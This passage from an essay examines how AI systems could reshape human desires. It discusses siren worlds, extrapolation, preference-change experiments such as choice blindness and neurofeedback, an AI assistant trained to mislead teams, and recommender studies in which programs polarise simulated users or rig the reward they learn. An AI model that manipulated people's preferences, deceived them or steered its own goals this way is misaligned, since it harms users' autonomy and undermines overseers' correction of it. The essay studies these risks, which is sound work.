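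Switching the goal from pleasure to desire therefore rules out the electrodes only while the system cannot change the sponsor's desires. It also makes failure harder to notice. Friends would notice at once if a man had wires in his head and a fixed grin, but they might see nothing wrong if he had taken up a new hobby and talked about it sensibly.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, discuss the proposal to make an AI want what people want before it becomes too powerful to control, and argue that people's wants are difficult to specify. If the system can change those wants, its developer has to choose whether its goal should change with them, even if the specification is perfect. A goal fixed to people's wants on a certain date would become outdated as they changed their minds, but a goal that followed their wants would give the system a reason to influence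 them.

### Siren worlds

In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, Armstrong (2014) argues that a natural safeguard, letting a person look at the result first, can fail badly when the system has many possible results to choose from.

The argument begins with an evil superintelligent AI whose builders have restricted it to designing future worlds and showing them to human judges, with a plan for bringing each one about. If the judges approve a world, the plan makes it real. The restrictions force the AI to carry out these steps honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of worlds.

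The AI would design a "siren world", a future that seems irresistible but hides terrible suffering. The judges' values, questions and methods of checking are much simpler than a whole future, so the AI can satisfy every check and put the suffering where they don't reach.

Armstrong then argues that the danger doesn't require an evil AI. Siren worlds are possible futures whether or not anyone designs them, so an unlimited search for the future that judges like best could find one. He considers the reply that good worlds should be more common, since a siren world needs both the suffering and the means to conceal it. Even if that's right, there is a second danger, which he calls "marketing worlds". These need not conceal anything evil, and they score highest because everything in them serves to impress the judge. Happy people in a good world don't spend their days announcing that they are happy,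 so a world full of puppets that did could easily score higher on any test an outside observer might use.

Extra checks don't remove the difficulty, because a search that must satisfy a summary, an automated test and a human inspector selects for worlds that get past all three.

Armstrong describes how a siren world might win him over. It looks wrong and a little frightening at first, but the longer he studies it, the better he seems to understand his own values. It gives him new ideas about what is good and then confirms them, and each doubt ends up reassuring him further. So the judge of such a world may come away with new values as well as a false belief about the world. Learning later of the hidden suffering would correct the belief but might not restore his original values.

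The same thing could happen with one person's life. Suppose a system compares many possible decades for a user and picks the one the user would rate highest at the end. Living through a decade would change the standards the user judged it by, so the search would favour decades that made the user easy to please.

### Why a stronger search is more dangerous

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one possible world in a thousand is good, and one in a billion is a siren world that looks better than any good one. If the judge picks whichever world looks best, the risk of choosing a siren world grows with the number of worlds searched.

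| Worlds searched | Chance of finding a good world | Chance of finding a siren world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 0.001% |
| 100 million | almost 100% | about 10% |
| 10 billion | almost 100% | over 99.99% |

Searching beyond ten thousand worlds barely raises the chance of finding a good one but steadily raises the chance that the judge will pick a siren.

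This is why Armstrong recommends limiting the search, or accepting any world that is good enough instead of looking for the best. A thousand random worlds would almost certainly include no siren, but he thinks they would include no good world either, and that finding one might require searching a trillion. He suggests comparing only the roughly 33 million worlds that would follow from 25 important yes-or-no decisions. He excludes any decision that involves switching on an AI that itself tries to impress the judges.

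One commenter objected that people's values are interconnected. A car designed for speed and efficiency will be aerodynamic even if nobody asks for that, and a society with little poverty will probably have other good features. The commenter accepted that a malevolent AI could build a siren world but doubted that a marketing world would arise without one. The reply was that some worlds may have plenty of two good things, but the world with the most of one has little of the other, as a world with as many bananas as possible probably has no apples.

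I think the car example works only when the unstated quality helps produce the stated one. A car needs to be aerodynamic to be fast, but approval is easier to win from a judge who is neither well informed nor hard to impress.

Another commenter questioned whether the best-looking world should be any worse than a random acceptable one. Suppose successive units of effort spent on improving people's lives raise the judge's rating by 10, 8, 6 and 4, while each unit spent on appearances raises it by 5. A system with three units spends them all on people's lives, and a system with twenty spends the other seventeen on appearances, so people's lives are equally good in both cases. A stronger search makes things worse only if impressing the judge uses up something people need, such as their time or their freedom to complain. This condition often holds for a system that changes wants, because it may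 remove a want the person had good reason to keep.

Accepting the first good-enough world can also fail. A commenter pointed out that worlds run by an AI with slightly wrong goals might look like siren worlds and be far from rare. If one world in 500 were of this kind and one in 1,000 were good, the first to pass inspection would be bad two times out of three, however short the search.

### Extrapolation as an answer to manufactured desire

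Extrapolation asks what people would want after reflection, not what they happen to approve now. This seems to avoid the problem, but extrapolation still has to start from an existing person. Yudkowsky writes that it must climb "from the foothills of your current self".

Suppose the process starts from Ines after two years with the system, tells her that the system picked birds because they were cheap, and gives her a year to think. She may still conclude that the aviary suits her and that her musical ambition was vanity, because she judges the news with attitudes the system gave her. Starting from the Ines of two years earlier might lead back to the cello. The process needs a rule for choosing which Ines to start from, and asking her won't provide one if each version would choose herself.

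Extrapolating everyone's wants together gives some protection, since a few bird lovers would have little effect on what humanity agrees about. A system that had shaped most people's wants in the same direction would remove that protection, because the effect of its influence would look like agreement among people.

The order of experiences could matter as well. Suppose a man is undecided, at 5 on a scale from 0 (living alone) to 10 (living in a busy household). A month alone moves him halfway towards 0, and a month in company moves him halfway towards 10. If he spends the month alone first, he ends at 6.25 and prefers company. In the opposite order, he ends at 3.75 and prefers to be alone. If he keeps alternating, he ends up swinging between about 3.3 and 6.7, and his preference always depends on the last month. Real people can remember both months and compare them, so they may depend less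 on order than he does, but it would be surprising if order never mattered. Framing could have a similar effect if the process described the same month as "peaceful" or "lonely".

Yudkowsky's partial answer is to work out the result in different ways and leave options open where the results diverge. The conclusion for the undecided man would then be that he has no settled wish. This is sensible, but ten experiences can come in 3,628,800 orders, and someone must decide which orders to try, which experiences to include and how much disagreement to tolerate.

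That person could determine the outcome without falsifying anything. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions may lead to different stable results, and that the programmers' choices may greatly affect humanity's future. He adds that a bird singing outside their window might also do so, but a programmer who tries many versions and keeps a favourite is selecting the result, unlike the bird. He calls this gerrymandering and would allow about three attempts, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence, where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice. By the same measure, a free choice among all possible orders of ten experiences amounts to nearly 22 bits.

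He also proposes that any search among versions of the process should be small, settle for a satisfactory result, and end with a "Last Judge" who looks at the outcome and can only approve or reject it. These limits resemble the ones Armstrong recommended ten years later. They usefully restrain programmers who want to be restrained, but they do not protect against a system or company that aims for a particular answer.

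Armstrong (2015) raises a further difficulty in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*. If reflection stops once a person fully approves of their own values, the test for stopping doesn't depend on the values they began with. There may be many such stopping points, and some could be stable without being good. Ines's love of birds, together with her approval of it, might be one of them. Extrapolation can therefore expose a manufactured desire that depends on a mistake or conflicts with the person's other values, but it may preserve one that a system has made consistent with them. Carroll and colleagues later included a form of extrapolation among eight formal objectives for systems that can change preferences.

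### Conitzer's ants

Ines understands both cellos and birds, but a superintelligent system might have options that no human could understand. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2025) asks what following people's wishes would mean in that case, and writes seven short memoirs by imagined humans who serve ants. These humans must do what the ants would want in terms of the ants' own concepts, which may differ from what humans think is good for ants.

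In the first memoir, humans build bridges and spear anteaters but never study disease, so they can't help when colonies start dying. In the second, they breed anteaters and release them beside the colonies, because they find killing anteaters so satisfying. They create the need they then meet, as in Galbraith's complaint about producers. The humans in the next three memoirs are more tightly restricted. In one they may study but go on doing the same tasks, in another they may only give the ants information, and in another they may act only in ways that ants could recognise. Each time, a fungus kills many ants that freer humans could have saved. In the sixth, humans fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants, but treat the anthill as sacred and leave it exactly as it is.

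The seventh memoir comes closest to extrapolation. Its narrator builds spaceships that carry ants at nearly the speed of light, so that time slows for them and they can watch other colonies develop quickly. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided that the ants would probably want this. The Council gave up explaining such things to ants long ago and now interprets their behaviour, though its members disagree about how.

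Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that understood space travel would have to be a very different creature. If the Council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting on its own view of what is good for them. Whoever runs the extrapolation has more freedom here than in the case of the undecided man, because no ant can object that the Council has misunderstood.

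The analogy probably exaggerates the gap for many human desires. People can describe what they want, ask questions and learn. Conitzer thinks language, culture and some help from AI might let them understand much more than they do now, though he is not confident that they could understand everything important. The analogy is most useful for options that people could not understand even after a long explanation.

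He also assumes "no cyborgs and no biohacking," so the ants stay physically much as they are, and none of the memoirs has humans reshaping what ants want. This keeps his question clear, but it excludes the option most relevant to manufactured desire. A Council free to alter the ants could breed them to be eager to board the spaceships, then cite their eagerness as evidence that it had guessed correctly.

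## 2005 to 2026: experiments that change preferences with designed stimuli

A system that reaches people through screens and headsets can change what they want only through what they experience, whereas the humans in Conitzer's memoirs could have changed what the ants want by breeding them. Since 2005, psychologists and neuroscientists have shifted people's preferences in the laboratory without arguing for the change. Most of these preferences were weak to begin with, such as which of two strangers' faces was more attractive.

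### Choice blindness

In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. According to *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), people objected on only 13% of those trials. On most of the others they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. The psychologists called this choice blindness.

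*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) tested whether accepting the wrong photograph also changes which face people prefer. After the first round of choices, 40 people chose again from the same pairs, this time with no swaps. They picked the same face as before in 93.3% of the pairs that hadn't been swapped the first time, but in only 56.6% of those that had. When they hadn't noticed the swap, they picked the same face only 43.8% of the time, so they chose the face they had first rejected more often than not. At the end, they rated each face separately on a ten-point scale. They rated the face they had first chosen 1.2 points higher than the other in pairs without a swap, and 0.2 points higher in pairs with one.

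People look at a swapped face for longer, and familiarity alone can make a face more attractive. In another experiment, 20 people spent ten seconds looking at the face they had rejected, with no pretence that they had chosen it. They stuck to their first choice 78.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% for 20 people who had experienced the swap. Familiarity may explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

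The card trick also avoids a flaw in older research on how people come to value what they have chosen. Psychologists used to ask people to rate items, choose between two of them, and rate them again. In 2010 Chen and Risen found that the chosen item's rating rose and the rejected item's fell even when people made both ratings before they chose. The choice couldn't have caused that change, and probably revealed a preference that the first rating had measured badly. With a swap, the experimenter decides which face the person seems to have chosen, so the result can't come from preferences the person already had.

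Research that avoids this flaw has found smaller effects, or none. Johansson and colleagues cite an average effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation across four such studies, compared with nearly three quarters in their own. *Does choice change preferences* describes a large online experiment with lotteries for real money, which found no sign that choosing a lottery made people value it more. People can read a lottery's odds and prizes, so they may rely less on their past choices to judge it than they would with faces, which give them less information. In *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, 22 people liked faces more after choosing them in what was really a random draw, and the effect remained after they learned that the draw had been random.

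Some of these changes fade quickly. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, ran a computerised version with 32 people in Singapore, 25 of whom rated the faces again about 16 days later. On the first day, people rated the chosen face 0.91 standard deviations above the rejected one when they had explained their real choice, and 0.38 above it when they had explained a swapped one. At the follow-up, the differences were 0.58 and 0.55. With 25 people, the study could have missed a small lasting effect, but most of the original gap between the two conditions had disappeared. However, Johansson and colleagues cite an experiment on holiday destinations in which some changes were still measurable three years after a sham choice.

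### Political attitudes a week later

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues asked 140 people in Sweden to rate their agreement with 12 policy proposals, such as returning elementary schools to state control, on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then moved two of each participant's answers to the opposite side of the scale. The experimenter went through four answers with each participant, including the two altered ones, and asked half the participants to explain their positions. Throughout, participants could change an answer using a button on the screen.

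Participants corrected about half of the altered answers and accepted the rest. They rated the same proposals again a few minutes later and about a week later. The psychologists then repeated the whole experiment with 232 people. The table gives the average shift towards the false answer, in points on the scale.

| Comparison | Participants | Minutes later | A week later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
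| Altered answers against unaltered ones | 140 | 12.8 | 4.6 |
| Altered answers against unaltered ones | 232 | 12.1 | 7.3 |
| Accepted alterations against corrected ones | 140 | 21.6 | 13.3 |
| Accepted alterations against corrected ones | 232 | 20.9 | 13.8 |

Comparing altered with unaltered answers gives the safer estimate, because the software picked at random which answers to alter. Participants chose which alterations to correct, and tended to correct the answers they had been surest of. By that comparison, a few minutes of false feedback moved the average attitude by about 12 points at first and 5 to 7 points after a week.

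Some shifts reversed the participant's position. A week later, participants were still on the opposite side of the scale from their original answer for 41% of the accepted alterations in the first experiment and 47% in the second. For unaltered answers, the figures were 12% and 17%. Having to explain an accepted answer increased the immediate shift by about 10 points, but people who talked for longer did not shift further.

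The experiment shows that a stated position on a policy can change without any new argument or fact about the policy, but it doesn't show whether people's desires or only their beliefs changed. Someone who agrees that the state should run schools may want this to happen, or may only believe that it would work better.

### Whether people notice the swap

Researchers at the University of Tübingen doubt that people are as blind to the swaps as the name suggests. In *Restoring sight*, 41 participants chose between colour photographs, and a computer swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers revealed the trick and asked which trials it had affected, participants identified about five in six of the swaps they had let pass. Nine of the ten people who had never objected said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the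 experiment.

With photographs of faces, 23 other participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported at the time, and about a third of the trials they named had involved no swap. Faces are apparently harder to keep track of. But the participants' pupils widened more on swapped trials than on ordinary ones, a common sign of surprise, even when they never reported the swap. Johansson and colleagues had cited earlier measurements in which pupils widened only when people reported noticing, and this conflict remains unresolved. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed unreliable, so whether people report a swap depends partly on how much they trust the experimenter.

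If people often notice a swap and go along with it, choice blindness is weaker evidence of how well they know their own minds. The swap may still change what they prefer, since some participants in Tübingen decided on reflection that the other picture was better. Others may later repeat the false answer just to seem consistent, so part of the measured shift may reflect politeness rather than a changed preference. A week's delay makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

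Johansson and colleagues suspect that people infer their own tastes partly from what they seem to have chosen, much as an observer would. *The right face at the wrong place* lists several rival explanations, including faulty memory and cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting attitudes. Sleegers et al. (2024), in *When replication fails*, discuss their failure to reproduce the results of a major experimental design in dissonance research, but say this doesn't refute the theory.

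If the inference explanation is right, a system that keeps the record of someone's choices has some influence over what that person thinks they like. Ines's system might have led her to think she liked birds, without arguing in their favour, by falsely telling her that she had lingered over every film about them since the first week.

### Changing liking with a green disc

Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues (2016), in *Differential Activation Patterns in the Same Brain Region*, used decoded neurofeedback to change people's preferences for faces. Participants rated 400 faces from one to ten, then rated 240 of those faces again in a brain scanner. The researchers fitted a program to predict each of these second ratings from activity in the cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the brain's two halves.

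Over the next three days, participants lay in the scanner and saw faces that they had rated as neutral. After each face, they had to regulate their brain activity "somehow" to enlarge a green disc, with no other instructions. A larger disc earned them more money. For 12 people, the disc grew when their brain activity resembled the pattern for faces they liked, and for another 12, when it resembled the pattern for faces they disliked.

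Twenty minutes after the last session, the first group liked the faces more than before and the second group liked them less. Ratings of neutral faces that had not appeared in the sessions did not change significantly, nor did the ratings of six people who saw the same faces without feedback. Both groups earned about the same amount, so money alone can't explain why their ratings moved in opposite directions. Afterwards, participants could not guess their group better than chance.

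The published test statistics imply that the average rise was about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, and the average fall about 0.96 times. So the great majority of participants probably moved in the intended direction. People whose brain activity shifted more also changed their ratings more, with a correlation of 0.57 after allowing for the difference between the groups.

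The researchers used no picture, slogan or story to favour any of the faces. They chose a direction in advance and rewarded each step towards it, and participants found the steps by trial and error. The procedure fits the definition of a manufactured desire in every respect but one: participants came to like photographs without wanting to do anything about them. It also required a hospital-sized scanner, three days of willing effort, and faces that people had no particular feelings about.

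### Adversaries that learn to steer

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used neural networks to model how people choose, then trained a second program, the adversary, to push those choices towards a target. The adversary succeeded with human participants in all three tasks tested: repeatedly picking between options that might pay out, responding to some signals and holding back for others, and making a social decision.

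In the task with payouts, the experiment obtained the reward information from a server before each choice. A simplified example shows how much a program can influence choices with this setup. Suppose a player picks box A or box B in each of ten rounds, staying with a box after a prize and switching after a blank. The program is designed to steer the player toward A, but it must put five prizes in each box so that neither is better overall.

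If the player starts with A, the program can put all the prizes for both boxes in the first five rounds. The player wins five times with A, never sees B's prizes, and ends up choosing A in eight rounds out of ten. But under the same schedule, a player who starts with B would choose A only twice. A program that observes the first move can prevent this by leaving B empty in that round and putting all the prizes in the next five. The player then switches to A at once and picks it in seven rounds. The program needs both an accurate model of the player and the ability to react to the player's choices.

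The player wants prizes throughout, and only their beliefs about where to find them change, as with the fluoride toothpaste. The 2020 experiments are early evidence that a program can learn to steer people, but none of the three tasks was designed to change what people value for its own sake.

Later work has mostly improved methods for steering choices. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, launched a competition to test whether quantitative models of learning could shape choices better than general psychological principles. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) published the results, which favoured the models, in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* mentions education and public health as possible uses and calls for ethical guidelines.

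In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI assistant helped teams of people honestly for ten rounds and then tried to mislead them for fifteen. Twelve teams had an assistant that used a psychologist's model of how people come to trust advice, and thirteen had one whose model came from machine learning. Both assistants lowered scores below the level projected from the honest rounds, the machine-learned one by more, but the teams still wanted high scores.

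### Worlds that a system generates

A photograph or a disc is a tiny part of anyone's experience. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind previewed in August 2025, generates a much larger part. It is a world model, here meaning a system that produces an environment and updates it as the user acts. Users can now ask for an interactive environment that once took a studio to build. In *Project Genie*, Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026) announced that subscribers in the United States to Google's AI Ultra plan could use a prototype to create and explore their own worlds.

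Researchers could use generated worlds to test how an environment changes what people want, an experiment that would have been very expensive in 2005. They could measure people's preferences, randomly assign them to worlds that favour different activities, and see a month later how they spend their own time and money. The comparison world would have to be equally enjoyable, because otherwise a change might only reflect how much people enjoyed the experience. Chatbot trials in 2025 and 2026 used some of this approach, but a conversation leaves out most of what researchers could control in a generated world.

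An interactive world also produces the information that a steering program needs. Each time a user turns towards one thing and away from another, the system gets information about that user's interests and can change the next scene in response, which a film can't do. The laboratory results above don't show whether this extra information makes a large difference to what people want.

### What a superintelligent system could add

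The first reason to expect larger effects is that a superintelligent system would have better models of people. In the example above, a more accurate model of the player made the difference between eight picks and two, and in *Learning to Lie* the machine-learned model did more damage. Strandberg and colleagues could not tell in advance which participants would accept an altered answer, so they altered answers at random, and participants corrected about half of them. A system that knew which answers a person was least sure of could alter only those. But better prediction helps only if the preference can be changed, and an excellent model of a very stable preference would mostly predict that it will stay the same.

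A more capable system could also search through far more stimuli. How much this helps depends on how the stimuli's effects are distributed. Suppose their effects on a desire follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of two points on a 100-point scale. About one stimulus in a thousand would raise the desire by 6 points or more, one in a million by at least 9.5, and one in a billion by at least 12. Searching a billion stimuli instead of a thousand would therefore only double the effect. If a few stimuli are instead far more powerful than the bell curve predicts, as Armstrong imagined for siren worlds, a larger search would eventually find them. The experiments here don't establish which distribution is right, and much of the disagreement about superintelligence and desire is probably about this question.

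A stimulus that works perfectly on a model of a person may exploit an error in the model and work less well on the person. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that tiny image changes designed to fool computer vision also shift what people see, but far less than they shift the models' outputs. The harder a system searches, the more often it will find errors in its model, unless it keeps checking the results against the real person.

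With continuous feedback, a system could check whether it was changing a person's preferences. To get opposite results from identical instructions, Shibata and colleagues needed to give feedback after every trial, which required a brain scanner. A superintelligent system might learn enough from a person's voice, gaze and choices to do without a scanner. This is plausible for fleeting reactions, which show quickly. It is harder for lasting wants, because a system trying to change what someone will want in five years must either wait a long time to find out whether it worked or rely on early signs that may mislead it.

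Apart from the three days of neurofeedback, these experiments changed preferences within a single session, but a system that supplied most of someone's experience could continue for years. Suppose that a weekly session moves an attitude by 12 points and that 60% of the shift survives until the next one, roughly as in Strandberg and colleagues' larger experiment. If every session added as much as the first, the total shift would level off at about 30 points, or at about 19 with the 36% that survived in the smaller experiment. If the sessions were daily and 60% still survived each week, the attitude would move across the whole scale within two weeks.

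People are unlikely to behave as they do in this calculation, because repeating a trick gives them more chances to see through it. Taya and colleagues found that participants who had noticed one swap were much more likely to notice others. Even so, seven of the 12 people who noticed a swap failed to report at least one later swap. A capable system would also vary its methods. The calculation still shows why an effect that fades after one session can matter when the sessions keep going.

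### Which limits would remain

Some limits on changing preferences come from people themselves. *Preference change through choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) opens with a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard in which an inquisitor offers heretics a choice between cake and death. A card trick would not reverse that preference. Hunger, pain and the fear of death have biological causes that persist whatever a person sees or hears, and they have survived every kind of upbringing. People can override these drives, as they do when they fast or risk their lives for a cause, but the drives probably make some desires impossible to produce or very hard to sustain.

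This limit protects less than it seems to. A system that can easily satisfy hunger has no reason to remove it. Hunger also doesn't determine what a person eats, with whom, or how much of the day they spend on it. Ines kept all her basic drives while the system replaced her interest in the cello with an interest in birds.

Strong preferences also seem harder to move than weak ones. In Strandberg and colleagues' larger experiment, participants' confidence averaged 77 out of 100 for the answers they corrected and 58 for those they accepted. Shibata and colleagues used only neutral faces. None of these experiments made a person indifferent to something they loved, so they offer little direct support for the claim that a system could produce any desire it chose. Strandberg and colleagues also cite research in which people's party affiliation stayed the same over almost four decades. That stability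 is partly due to human nature, but some of it may be due to how those voters lived, since nobody was controlling most of what they saw and heard.

People also differ in how easily they are influenced, but this mainly limits methods that treat everyone alike. In the same experiment, 29% of participants corrected neither altered answer and 30% corrected both. Those who did better on a short test of careful reasoning corrected more. A system that adjusted to each person could try something else on those who resisted. Its task would take longer and require more resources, but differences between people would be a real barrier only if some people resisted everything it could try.

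The small size of the effects mostly reflects the limits of present tools. Researchers used a few photographs, a card trick, a survey on a tablet or a disc on a screen, and their ethics committees would not have approved a serious attempt to change what someone lives for. The results show a minimum for how much experience can change preferences but don't establish a maximum, so it would be a mistake to read a shift of 5 to 7 points as the most that any system could achieve. It would also be a mistake to assume that a hundred times the effort would produce a hundred times the shift.

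Fading is harder to classify. Participants in Singapore returned to their ordinary lives for 16 days and saw many other faces. Their ratings may have recovered because human preferences drift back by themselves, in which case a superintelligent system would face the same resistance. If they recovered because of what participants saw and did during those days, a system that controlled these influences could prevent the recovery, as the earlier argument about Hayek's markets suggests. An experiment could separate these explanations by varying what people do between the session and the follow-up.

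Participants in Strandberg and colleagues' experiments could leave at any time, and laws or product design could guarantee users of a generated world the same freedom, which isn't a fact about human psychology or the tools. It would limit long exposure more than anything else on this list, since a system can't influence someone who has switched it off. But people leave only if they want to, and a system that can change other desires might be able to change that one. The button for changing an answer was in front of participants the whole time, and they left about half of the altered answers as they were.

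## 2019 to 2024: why training to satisfy users can reward changing them

In these experiments, researchers decided in advance which way to move a preference. A recommender system can push preferences in a direction that nobody at the company chose, because training keeps whatever behaviour raises the score.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that social media platforms can reward the software that selects posts for changing what users like. The reward is typically based on click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what they see. The software can raise click-through by showing people things they like, but Russell argued that it can do better by changing what they like so that their clicks are easier to predict. He also argued that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable.

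A more predictable reader isn't necessarily more satisfied. Suppose one reader clicks on half of all articles, with no pattern the software can find, and another clicks on nine in ten articles about a single politician and ignores the rest. The software can get 50 clicks per hundred recommendations from the first reader and 90 from the second, even if the first enjoys reading more. As in the earlier case with two goods, the software can get more clicks by changing a reader's tastes first, though Carroll and colleagues showed in 2024 that this depends on how far ahead it plans.

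### Incentives that a training method can hide

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, considered a recommender whose score depends on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by making better predictions or by changing its audience so that their clicks are easier to predict. They call any change that a program causes in its own data "auto-induced distributional shift". Some of these changes are welcome, such as when a program that warns drivers of collisions changes its data by preventing crashes.

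An incentive for a behaviour is present, in their terms, if the behaviour would raise the program's score. It is revealed if the program would learn the behaviour given unlimited capacity and training, and hidden if it would not. Many recommenders learn only from the immediate click, which should hide any incentive to change users, because the benefit of changing them comes later.

Krueger and colleagues built some simple tests to see what might reveal such an incentive. In one, a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses half a point in the current round and adds a full point to the next. A program that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. But the training method counted only the current round, so the program was supposed to learn to defect. Changing a user's tastes can likewise lose a click today and gain extra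 clicks later.

Ordinary training led to defection, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth. With this addition, the programs often learned to cooperate. Copies that happened to cooperate scored higher because they benefited from their own cooperation in earlier rounds, so the method duplicated them. The scoring rule had not changed, and no copy had planned ahead.

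Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, sometimes failed the test even without any population. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time because it overestimated the reward for cooperating. The overestimate arose because a program that cooperates now has usually just cooperated.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose readers became more interested in a topic after seeing an article on it, and came back more often if the top article suited them. Over 20 runs, population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner than ordinary training, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. Among programs that were less than 60% accurate, it caused less change than ordinary training did. This fits the worry that better systems will exploit opportunities to change users' interests more,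 though it comes from one toy environment.

Within a few hundred steps, a single type of reader typically made up the whole audience. Some of the improvement in accuracy may therefore have come from driving away readers who were hard to predict, without changing what anyone wanted. Similarly, if a real platform's users have more uniform tastes after a year, the platform may have changed their tastes, or users with different tastes may have left.

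The researchers tried to remove the incentive by rotating the copies among environments, so that no copy benefited from its own earlier influence. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### Choosing whom to ask

A click-based recommender has a fixed scoring rule, but many proposals for aligning more capable systems have the system learn its reward function from people, sometimes while it is already acting on what it has learned. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines when such a system could steer which reward function it learns.

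Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier career, so succeeding at it is worth 10 points, while succeeding at medicine is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. They call a learning process like this riggable.

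A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and a history *h* is a full record of what the system did and saw. Let *e*(*h*) be the average of the reward functions the system might learn from *h*, weighted by their probabilities. The learning process is unriggable if the sum of P(*h* | π) × *e*(*h*) over all histories is the same for every policy, which means the system's actions cannot change the reward function it should expect to learn.

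A stricter condition, being uninfluenceable, requires the goal to depend only on facts that the system can discover but not alter. If the parents always agree, asking either of them reveals such a fact. If each parent answers according to a separate coin toss, the child can't make "banker" more likely, so the process is unriggable. But the child can still change which answer it gets by choosing which parent to ask, so the process can be influenced.

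The researchers then trained programs on a small grid containing the two parents, some money and a stethoscope. A program lost 0.1 points for each step it took. When both parents would have said "doctor", the program learned never to ask. Until it asked, it treated the two careers as equally likely, so it valued walking straight to the money at 4.9 points, although the walk scored −0.1 under the goal the parents would have given it. When the parents disagreed, the program made a detour to collect the mother's answer, which it could already predict, and finished with 9.5 points instead of 9.9.

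If Ines's system had to satisfy whatever she said she wanted after two years, its goal would be riggable, because the system could influence her answer. It could also avoid asking her about music. Anyone checking for persuasion would miss this, because she would still wish to play the cello, but that wish wouldn't count toward the system's score.

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. A system told to pursue whatever goal someone will write down in an hour can write the goal itself. If it is instead told to pursue the goal the person would have written had nobody switched the system on, it gains nothing by tampering with the note. For Ines, this means using the inaction baseline, which would protect the cello. But it would also ignore anything the system introduced her to that she came to love for good reasons.

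If people can modify the learning process while it runs, the process will "almost certainly be riggable", according to the paper. So developers who keep the ability to correct a system's goals also leave it some opportunity to influence their corrections.

### Simulated users who could be polarised

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a recommender would find a plan that relied on changing its users. Reinforcement learning trains a system through rewards, here over a whole series of recommendations. Their program recommended 30 political articles one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a point for each click.

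The five simulated users ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and 10% for each of the others. Whenever the program showed users an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on articles from their own, up to 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can polarise people, but greatly simplified it.

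Annoying such a user can increase total clicks. Suppose each right-wing article adds 5 percentage points to the left-wing user's chance of clicking on left-wing ones, a figure I have invented. Showing 30 left-wing articles would bring in 12 clicks on average. Showing seven right-wing articles first would bring in fewer than one click, but the remaining 23 left-wing articles would bring in about 17.

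The program learned a plan of this kind for the four partisan users. It identified which side a user was on during roughly the first quarter of the series. In the second quarter it mainly showed articles from the opposing side, which the user seldom clicked on, and then it switched to the user's own side for the rest. It did not use this plan on the centrist, because nothing it could show would polarise that user. It also polarised partisan users who were not in its training.

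A cruder recommender performed about as well by picking sources at random for the first ten articles and then sticking with whichever had done best. A platform in this environment could therefore have avoided deliberate polarisation with little loss of performance, but training still produced the polarising plan every time the researchers repeated it.

Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, and in their simulation only the chance of a click changes. A real reader might click more because they had come to want their side to win or because they had come to believe that the other side was dangerous, but the simulation does not distinguish between these.

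### Measuring the shift and penalising it

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) built Russell's claim about predictability into the simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented tastes as directions on a circle, and everyone started near 130 degrees. Users whose tastes lay near 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. Users also drifted towards tastes they expected the feed to satisfy, much as Elster's fox lost interest in the grapes.

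The researchers scored each recommender in three ways, by how well the items users picked matched their tastes at the time, the tastes they started with, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. Random recommendations stood in for having no recommender.

| Recommender | By current tastes | By starting tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
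| Trained on immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained on long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
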